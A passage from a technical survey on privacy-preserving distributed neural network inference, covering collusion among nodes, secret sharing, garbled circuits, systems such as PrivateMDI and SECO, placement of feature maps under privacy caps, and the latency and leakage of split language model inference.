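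An attacker can create this situation deliberately. In a Sybil attack, one entity presents many identities to gain disproportionate influence, according to *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026). If a network has 1,000 honest workers and an attacker registers 1,000 more, a random selection of eight workers will include at least four of the attacker's about 64 percent of the time.

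*Fortytwo* (2025) describes a network whose nodes rank one another's answers. The network checks for nodes that rank each other in the top half far more often than chance would explain. This check might expose operators who collude to win votes, but not operators who only compare what their nodes received, since those operators can follow the protocol exactly.

*PlanetServe* (2025) has recognised organisations, such as research institutions, run the nodes that check other nodes' work. Tying these nodes to real-world identities makes false identities harder to create. The worker nodes that handle private data would need a similar rule, and even then two separate organisations could agree to share the data their nodes observe.

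### Shares that reveal nothing

Secret sharing divides a number into random-looking shares, and any set with fewer shares than a threshold reveals nothing about the number.

Additive sharing is the simplest kind. Suppose the source device shares x₁ = 2 among three nodes, using arithmetic that keeps only the last two digits of each result. It picks the first two shares at random from 0 to 99, say 37 and 81. The third share must be 84, because 37 + 81 + 84 = 202, which ends in 02.

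Two operators who pool 37 and 81 learn nothing about x₁. The third share could be any number from 0 to 99, all equally likely, and each would give a different secret. A better attack or a faster computer wouldn't help them, although a better attack can recover more from a plain slice.

Nodes can add shared numbers without communicating. In the toy network, h₃ is x₁ + x₂, and each node simply adds its two shares:

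| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Last two digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 2 | 37 | 81 | 84 | 02 |
| x₂ = 1 | 50 | 20 | 31 | 01 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 87 | 01 | 15 | 03 |

Multiplying by a known weight is just as easy, because each node can multiply its own share. A linear layer consists only of additions and multiplications by weights, so nodes that know the weights can compute it without exchanging anything.

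If the weights are secret too, the nodes have to multiply two shared numbers, x and y. Nikiel, Mirabi and Binnig, in *TrustDDL*, use a standard method that starts with shares of three prepared numbers: random a and b, and their product c. The nodes reveal only e = x − a and f = y − b, which look random, and then compute shares of

c + e·b + a·f + e·f = x·y

For example, if x = 2, y = 3, a = 5 and b = 7, then c = 35, e = −3 and f = −4. The result is 35 − 21 − 20 + 12 = 6. Each multiplication uses up one prepared triple and requires an exchange between the nodes.

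### Why ReLU is hard

ReLU depends on whether the secret number is negative, and no node can tell that from its own share. If the numbers from 50 to 99 stand for −50 to −1, the shares of 2 stand for 37, −19 and −16. If each node applied ReLU to its own share, the results would be 37, 0 and 0, which add up to 37 instead of 2.

TrustDDL finds the sign of a secret value by multiplying the value by a random positive number and revealing the product to every node. The product hides the value's size but shows its sign. Using this method for ReLU would reveal which units were active. That could be risky, since Hoefler and colleagues rebuilt identifiable faces from just the positions of an activation's largest values.

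A garbled circuit can compute ReLU without revealing the sign of its input. One party, the garbler, writes the calculation as a circuit of logic gates and gives each wire two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. The garbler then encrypts each gate's table so that one label from each input wire unlocks one output label. Another party, the evaluator, receives one label per input wire and runs the circuit without knowing which bits the labels stand for. A protocol called oblivious transfer lets a party with a private input get the right labels without telling the garbler which ones.

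The garbler knows what every label means, and the evaluator knows which labels came up. If they collude, they can read all the inputs.

Language models have other non-linear steps, which Thomas and colleagues describe as the bottleneck in secret-sharing systems. Some designers replace these steps with simpler approximations, which can make the model less accurate.

### Leaving the hard steps to a trusted device

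If a trusted device can compute the non-linear steps itself, the untrusted nodes only need to do the linear ones. In *GenomeOcean Anywhere*, Yang and Liu (2026) built such a system for a DNA model with 15 billion parameters, 96 percent of them in sub-networks called experts. Volunteers run the experts in their web browsers. A trusted coordinator, which can be the user's own machine, holds the other 4 percent.

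Without secret sharing, dividing the work among experts hid very little. A worker that held one expert from every layer could identify 46,766 of 47,535 tokens.

The protected version splits the input into three shares, one for each worker, so that any two workers' results are enough to recover the output. For example, if the secret is 2 and the random number is 5, the shares are 2 + 5, 2 + 10 and 2 + 15, or 7, 12 and 17. Anyone with two of the shares can work out the random number and then the secret. If each worker multiplies its share by 3, the results are 21, 36 and 51, and any two of them give 6, the secret times 3, in the same way. The coordinator can therefore finish even if one worker disconnects, but two colluding workers can recover the input.

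*Lagrange Coded Computing* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2018) extended this method to any calculation made of additions and multiplications. The extended method guarantees that colluding workers learn nothing as long as there are no more of them than a chosen limit. The guarantee requires whole numbers in a fixed range, like the two-digit numbers above, but neural networks use decimals. *Analog Lagrange Coded Computing* (Soleymani, Mahdavifar and Avestimehr, 2020) adapted the method to decimals and found that more random noise improves privacy but makes the result less accurate.

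Yang and Liu used noise about 1,000 times as large as the data. They calculated that one worker could learn at most 0.92 bits about each token in a forward pass, while identifying a token takes about 12 bits. In a four-worker version designed to withstand two colluders, the pair could learn at most 3 bits. Exact secret sharing leaks nothing, but these small amounts can add up if the user runs the same text repeatedly. After 13 passes, the limit for one worker would no longer rule out identifying the token.

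In a test with three browser workers on one graphics card, the protected system took 220 to 376 milliseconds per token, compared with 93 without protection. It took longest when it also hid which experts the model used.

### PrivateMDI

Jafarian Dehkordi and colleagues designed PrivateMDI for a client with private data and a company with a private model. PrivateMDI divides the model's layers among clusters of nearby servers, as in a layer-wise chain, and protects the calculations within each cluster. Each cluster has T + 2 servers, including a garbler and an evaluator.

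For a layer with weights W, the protocol works as follows:

1. In advance, the client picks a random mask c and sends it to the company in encrypted form. The company adds a random number s of its own and computes Wc + s without decrypting c. This uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers.
2. The client sends x − c to the first cluster.
3. The garbler and the T computing servers hold additive shares of W and s. Each computes its part, and the garbler adds the parts to get W(x − c) − s.
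4. A garbled circuit adds Wc + s, which leaves Wx. It then applies ReLU and subtracts a new mask.
5. The garbler passes the masked result on to the next layer or cluster. At the end, the client removes the last mask.

With W = 3, x = 2, c = 5 and s = 4, the garbler gets 3 × (−3) − 4 = −13. The circuit adds 15 + 4 = 19 to this result, which gives 6, the correct value of Wx. No server sees x or Wx unmasked.

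The design allows for collusion among up to T servers in a cluster. It assumes that the garbler doesn't collude with the evaluator, that the servers don't collude with the client or the company, and that all parties follow the protocol. Under these assumptions, the servers learn nothing about the client's data or the model's weights. However, the formal proofs cover only one compromised party at a time, so they don't directly apply to a coalition of T servers.

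If the garbler and evaluator colluded, they could read Wc + s from the circuit's labels and recover Wx. If there are eight clusters and each server independently has a 5 percent chance of being malicious, the chance that the garbler and evaluator are both malicious in at least one cluster is about 2 percent. One operator running both under different names would again defeat this protection.

PrivateMDI took 0.09 seconds to classify a handwritten digit with MiniONN, a small network. For larger pictures, it took 2.73 seconds with AlexNet and 3.63 seconds with VGG16, using eight clusters (at least 24 servers) in both tests. These times leave out the preparation, which the system has to repeat for each picture.

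### SECO

*SECO* (Chen and Khisti, 2024) starts from a weakness in a simpler design, in which server A runs the first layers and server B runs the rest on a masked activation. A alone chooses the mask, so A and B can remove it if they collude. They can then use the weights of the first layers to reconstruct the input with the white-box search of He and colleagues.

SECO therefore uses three servers. A still holds the first layers, but B and C each hold a random share of the weights in every later layer. All three contribute to the mask after each of those layers. They also divide the key for the homomorphic encryption, so none can decrypt without the other two. For ReLU in the later layers, B is the garbler and C is the evaluator.

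Chen and Khisti assume that the servers follow the protocol and that none colludes with the user. They state that the input stays private even if any two servers collude, a stronger guarantee than PrivateMDI's.

The guarantee doesn't appear to hold if B and C work together. B knows what the circuit's labels mean, and C receives the labels for A's inputs, which include A's part of the mask. Together they could read those inputs and recover the activations of the later layers. They would then see as much as the last node in an ordinary layer-wise chain. The paper's proof for this pair relies on the security of garbled circuits, which requires that the garbler (B) and the evaluator (C) don't pool their information. The other two pairs, A with B and A with C, don't include both the garbler and the evaluator.

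With all the layers on B and C, SECO took 4.8 seconds to run MiniONN and 4.9 seconds to run LeNet. Preparation took much longer for ResNet32, a bigger network. With all but two of its layers on B and C, the servers spent 290 seconds and exchanged 21.6 gigabytes before the user sent anything.

Differences in machines and network connections probably account for most of the gap between these times, so they don't show that PrivateMDI is faster. Both groups also ran MiniONN with an older system called Falcon, which took 0.02 seconds in PrivateMDI's tests and 8.4 seconds in SECO's.

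Neither system prevents a server from returning false numbers. TrustDDL tolerates one dishonest server out of three by giving the servers overlapping shares and having them repeat each other's work. Any two servers then have enough shares to finish the calculation, so any two can also collude to read the private data.

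## What the protection costs and how to place the parts

A designer can limit what a node can observe without cryptography, either by giving it a smaller slice of every layer or by keeping more layers on the source device. Smaller slices increase traffic between devices. Extra local layers take time and memory on a device that often can't run the whole neural network.

### Counting the traffic

In a layer-wise chain, data crosses the network only where two neighbouring layers sit on different nodes. For an image network, *EdgeCoInfer* (2026) gives the size of each transfer as

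height × width × channels × bytes per number

When helpers divide every layer, they exchange data at nearly every layer. In the design of Baccour and colleagues, each helper keeps the partial sums for the maps it will hold next and sends the rest to the other helpers. If m helpers share a layer equally and its activation has N numbers, together they send

(m − 1) × N

Eight helpers therefore send seven times the activation at each layer.

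Our example is a network like the one *DistPrivacy* uses for CIFAR-10, with six convolutional layers followed by two dense ones. In this example, layers 1 and 2 each produce 64 maps of 32 by 32, layers 3 and 4 each produce 128 maps of 16 by 16, and layers 5 and 6 each produce 128 maps of 8 by 8. After each pair, a pooling step halves the height and width. The source device runs layer 1 and both dense layers. In the chain, one helper runs layers 2 to 4 and another runs layers 5 and 6.

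| Numbers sent after | Chain of two helpers | Every layer divided, two helpers | Every layer divided, eight helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 65,536 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| Layer 2 | 0 | 65,536 | 458,752 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 32,768 | 229,376 |
| Layer 4 | 8,192 | 32,768 | 229,376 |
| Layer 5 | 0 | 8,192 | 57,344 |
| Layer 6 | 2,048 | 10,240 | 59,392 |
| Total | 75,776 | 215,040 | 1,099,776 |

Dividing every layer between two helpers requires sending 2.8 times as much data as the chain. With eight helpers, it requires 14.5 times as much. For a picture of 3,072 numbers, the eight-helper total is 4.4 megabytes instead of 0.3, assuming four bytes per number sent.

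With eight helpers, most of the traffic comes from layers 2 to 4, where the activations are largest. Early activations are also the easiest to invert, so the layers that most need thin slices are the ones where slicing adds the most traffic.

Output splitting has a similar drawback. *FlexPie* (2025) compares ways of dividing image networks among four devices. Output splitting was the slowest of the basic methods because each device had to fetch maps from the other three. Cutting the maps into a grid of tiles was the fastest, but it gives every device all the weights of the layers it runs.

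In the microcontroller system of Lu and colleagues, three boards moved about 4.2 megabytes of activations per picture. Going from three boards to eight cut computing time from 15.4 to 7.1 seconds but raised communication time from 27.6 to 49.8 seconds.

Even short delays add up over so many exchanges. In another test, Lu and colleagues gave three identical boards equal shares of the work and added delays of 5, 10 and 20 milliseconds to their messages. A pass then took 49.2 seconds instead of 9.8. Giving less work to the boards with slow connections reduced this to 42 seconds. A limit on what each node may see restricts such shifts of work, because the best-connected board may already hold as many maps as the limit allows.

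### Choosing which node gets which maps

*DistPrivacy* treats the placement of feature maps as an optimisation problem. Let A(i, l, p) be 1 if node i handles map p at layer l, and 0 otherwise. The aim is to choose these values so as to minimise the total time for all requests. For one request, leaving out some details, the time is

Σₗ max (Oᵢⱼ / ρᵢ + tⱼ)

The sum is over the layers, and the maximum is over all pairs of nodes i and j. Oᵢⱼ is the amount of data that i sends to j before the layer starts, ρᵢ is i's sending speed, and tⱼ is the time j needs for its share of the layer. The formula uses the maximum because the next layer can't start until the slowest node finishes.

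If a helper holds eight of the 64 maps that enter layer 2 in the example, and the filters are 3 by 3, its share takes about 4.7 million multiplications. At the speeds that *DistPrivacy* assumes, a Raspberry Pi would finish in about 8 milliseconds and a small microcontroller in 118, so one microcontroller among eight helpers would delay the other seven.

The placement must satisfy several constraints:

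- The weights on each node fit in its memory.
- Each node's work stays within its computing capacity.
- The data each node sends stays within its bandwidth.
- Exactly one node handles each map.
- No helper receives more maps from a layer than the privacy cap allows.

The privacy cap is

Σₚ A(i, l, p) ≤ Nₗ(s)

Here s is the highest SSIM the user will tolerate in a reconstruction. The designers use their inversion tests to find Nₗ(s), the number of maps an attacker can have before the average SSIM exceeds s. The cap no longer applies once the network is deep enough that even a full set of maps doesn't push the average above s.

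For CIFAR-10, a tolerance of 0.4 limits each helper to 8 of the 64 maps from the first convolutional layer, 16 of 128 from the fourth, and 32 of 128 from the sixth. The first two caps require eight helpers and the last requires four. The cap at the sixth layer is slightly too high, because 32 maps scored 0.41 in the tests.

He and colleagues considered pictures unrecognisable below a level of 0.3. Using that level as the tolerance would allow each helper only four maps from the first layer, so the split would need 16 helpers. If all 16 shared every layer, the traffic in the worked example would double to about 2.3 million numbers.

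The caps are only as reliable as the attacks used to set them, and the PrivDFS tests suggest those attacks were weak. If a stronger attack appears, the designers have to lower the caps and accept more traffic. The caps also apply to each device separately, so they don't limit someone who owns several. Applying each cap to all of an owner's devices combined would be safer, if there were a way to identify who owns them.

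### The device that runs a dense layer

In *DistPrivacy*, the source device keeps the first and last layers, and each dense layer in between runs on a single device. The device that runs the first dense layer receives all the feature maps from the last convolutional layer.

If those maps reveal too much, the source device has to run that layer itself, as with the handwritten digits. The CIFAR-10 network appears to need this too at a tolerance of 0.4, since the attack scored 0.60 with all the maps from its sixth convolutional layer.

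In the face network, the attack scored only 0.26 even when given all 512 maps from a late layer. A single helper may therefore receive the complete activation and run the first dense layer. The helper's operator might not be able to rebuild the face, but could train an output layer to estimate the prediction. Keeping only the last layer at the source doesn't prevent this.

### Finding a placement quickly

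The placement problem is NP-hard, so no known method always finds the best answer quickly for large systems. Baccour and colleagues needed 15 minutes on an ordinary computer to find the best placement for one request to LeNet, a very small network, and five hours for ten requests.

*DistPrivacy* therefore uses a greedy method that places one map at a time. It ranks the helpers by

0.7 × time + 0.3 × (1 / bandwidth)

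and gives the map to the helper with the lowest score that meets all the constraints. If no helper qualifies, the system rejects the request.

The designers simulated 320 requests. When 70 percent of the helpers were microcontrollers and the rest were Raspberry Pis, the system rejected 29 percent of requests at a tolerance of 0.4. When at least half the devices were powerful, it served every request.

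In the simulated system, the effect of stricter privacy on latency depended on the number of devices. With few devices, the loosest tolerance, 0.8, gave the lowest latency because two helpers were enough. With more devices, stricter settings could be faster because more helpers worked in parallel.

This advantage may be smaller in practice, because the time formula treats each transfer as if it had the sender's full speed. In the worked example with eight helpers, each one sends 8,192 numbers to each of the others after layer 2. One transfer takes about 3.6 milliseconds at the simulation's Wi-Fi speed. A helper that makes its seven transfers one after another needs 25 milliseconds. If all eight helpers take turns on one Wi-Fi channel, the 56 transfers take about 200 milliseconds. Lu and colleagues' boards did get slower as their number grew.

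### What reinforcement learning gained and lost

In 2022, Baccour and colleagues replaced the greedy method with reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards for good decisions. The agent assigns one map at a time. It gets no reward if the chosen device lacks capacity or already holds its limit of maps, and it gets a penalty for choosing slow devices.

The agent was compared with a system that gave each whole layer to one device and ignored privacy. At a tolerance of 0.4, the agent's placements reduced latency by 30 percent for LeNet, 70 percent for the CIFAR-10 network and 40 percent for a mixture of networks. The larger networks sent more data than they did when each layer stayed on one device. These results also came from simulations that used much the same formula for transfer times.

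The agent rejected 28 percent of mixed requests, compared with 40 percent for the greedy method at the same tolerance. It did slightly worse than the greedy method on LeNet and the CIFAR-10 network, partly because it sometimes chose devices at random to detect changes in the system. When ten of its 20 helpers left, it made poor placements for a period and then adapted.

A more serious drawback is that the agent sometimes exceeds the privacy cap or assigns work to a device with no capacity left. It met every constraint for about 90 percent of LeNet and CIFAR-10 requests, 72 percent of mixed requests and 65 percent of requests to the larger VGG networks.

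The paper also reports that the agent met the constraints for more than 90 percent of individual layers in every type of network. However, one bad layer can expose the picture, so the success rate for whole networks matters more. If an agent handles each layer correctly 97 percent of the time, independently, it handles all 14 layers of a network correctly only 65 percent of the time. The greedy method checks the cap before it assigns a map, so it may refuse a request but won't assign a map that fails this check. A system could combine the two by letting the agent propose placements and blocking any that exceed the cap.

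Later methods also weigh privacy against speed. *Privacy-Aware Joint DNN Model Deployment and Partition Optimization* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) chooses where to store models, which server each user contacts and where to cut the network, minimising average delay over time subject to a privacy constraint. *Safe Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Aware Edge-Device Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) instead trains agents to minimise delay, energy use and an SSIM-based leakage penalty together. A penalty is more flexible than a constraint, but on its own it lets a system accept more leakage in exchange for speed.

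### Encrypting the links

Encrypting the links stops eavesdroppers but not the nodes' operators, and it can take a lot of time and energy on small devices. Mehrafrooz and colleagues divided MobileNet into three groups of consecutive whole layers and encrypted the activations with ASCON, a cipher designed for devices with little computing power. They evaluated three ARM processors, the Cortex-A7, A9 and A17. Encryption increased the time or energy each device used by a factor of 3 to 36. On a Cortex-A7, the first device's time rose from 0.122 to 4.432 seconds.

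They conclude that many systems of small devices will leave their links unencrypted. The figures may overstate the overhead, though. The first device spent more than four seconds encrypting one activation, which in MobileNet is a few megabytes at most. A faster implementation or a processor with built-in encryption would probably cut that time considerably.

Dividing every layer makes encryption more work because there is more data to protect. In the worked example, the eight helpers would have to encrypt 14.5 times as much data as the chain, although they would share the work.

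### Language models over a long distance

For a language model that generates one token at a time, the number of round trips usually matters more than the amount of data. A model with 32 transformer blocks needs 64 merges per token if distant nodes split the work within every block. At 80 milliseconds each, the merges alone would take more than five seconds per token. If a cloud server runs one continuous stretch of blocks, each token needs only one round trip.

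*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* reports timings for its split version of Mistral 7B, which works this way. One token took about 120 milliseconds:

| Part of the work | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Network round trip | 77 |
| Local graphics card | 26 |
| Cloud graphics card | 16 |
| Packing the data | 1 |

This is about 8.3 tokens a second, while the local card could run the whole model at about 39. Splitting a model this small makes little sense for someone who already owns such a card. The method is more useful for models that don't fit on the card, and the paper estimates 6 to 7 tokens a second for a 70-billion-parameter model.

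The system gains some speed by guessing several tokens ahead and having the server check them in one round trip. Each trip produced 1.2 to 1.3 tokens on average, and the speed rose to between 8.7 and 9.3 tokens a second. Computer code, which is repetitive, gained the most, reaching 10.5 tokens a second, while creative writing gained nothing. The output matched the ordinary method's in every test.

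The quality of the connection made a larger difference. The paper's model of the delay is

tokens per second = tokens per trip / (round-trip time + 0.043 seconds)

With a 20-millisecond round trip and no guessing, the split model generates about 16 tokens a second. One cloud provider sent all traffic through distant intermediate servers, which raised the round trip to 200–400 milliseconds and cut the speed to 1.2 tokens a second.

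### How much extra local layers help

The paper tests this system's privacy by training a small network to identify each token from the activation the cloud server receives.

| Transformer blocks kept local before the cloud | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| 2 | 58.8% |
| 4 | 44.3% |
| 6 | 44.8% |
| 8 | 34.8% |

Results varied by about 10 percent between runs, so the difference between four and six blocks means nothing.

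Each extra local block adds about 3 milliseconds per token. Keeping eight blocks at each end, to protect the reply as well as the prompt, would add 12 blocks and about 36 milliseconds. The speed would fall from 8.3 to about 6.4 tokens a second, and the local machine would hold half the model.

The recovery rates are a minimum because the attacker trained on only about 880 tokens. It had seen at most 3 percent of the model's vocabulary and had almost no chance of identifying the rest. The best-equipped attacker in the study by Luo and colleagues had far more training data and recovered more than 90 percent at every depth tested.

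*Unveiling the Depth-Performance Dilemma in Split-Federated Fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar test on GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B. As the cut moved deeper, privacy improved steeply over the first few blocks, levelled off in the middle of the network and was highest at the deepest cut. Against a trained attacker of this kind, the first few extra blocks may therefore add the most privacy per block.

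Local blocks protect the prompt much less if the server's operator knows their weights, as with an unmodified public model. Fan and Wang tested an attack that searches for token embeddings that would produce the activation the server received, then replaces each embedding with the nearest real token. With five local blocks, the attack recovered more than 98 percent of the prompt's tokens in most of the models tested. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, it took about seven minutes per prompt on one graphics card.

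Fan and Wang also varied the number of local blocks in the smallest Qwen3 model, after setting half of each activation's values to zero to make the attack harder. On general questions, the attack recovered 98.9 percent of tokens with two local blocks and 69.8 percent with seven. On medical questions, it still recovered 75.8 percent with seven.
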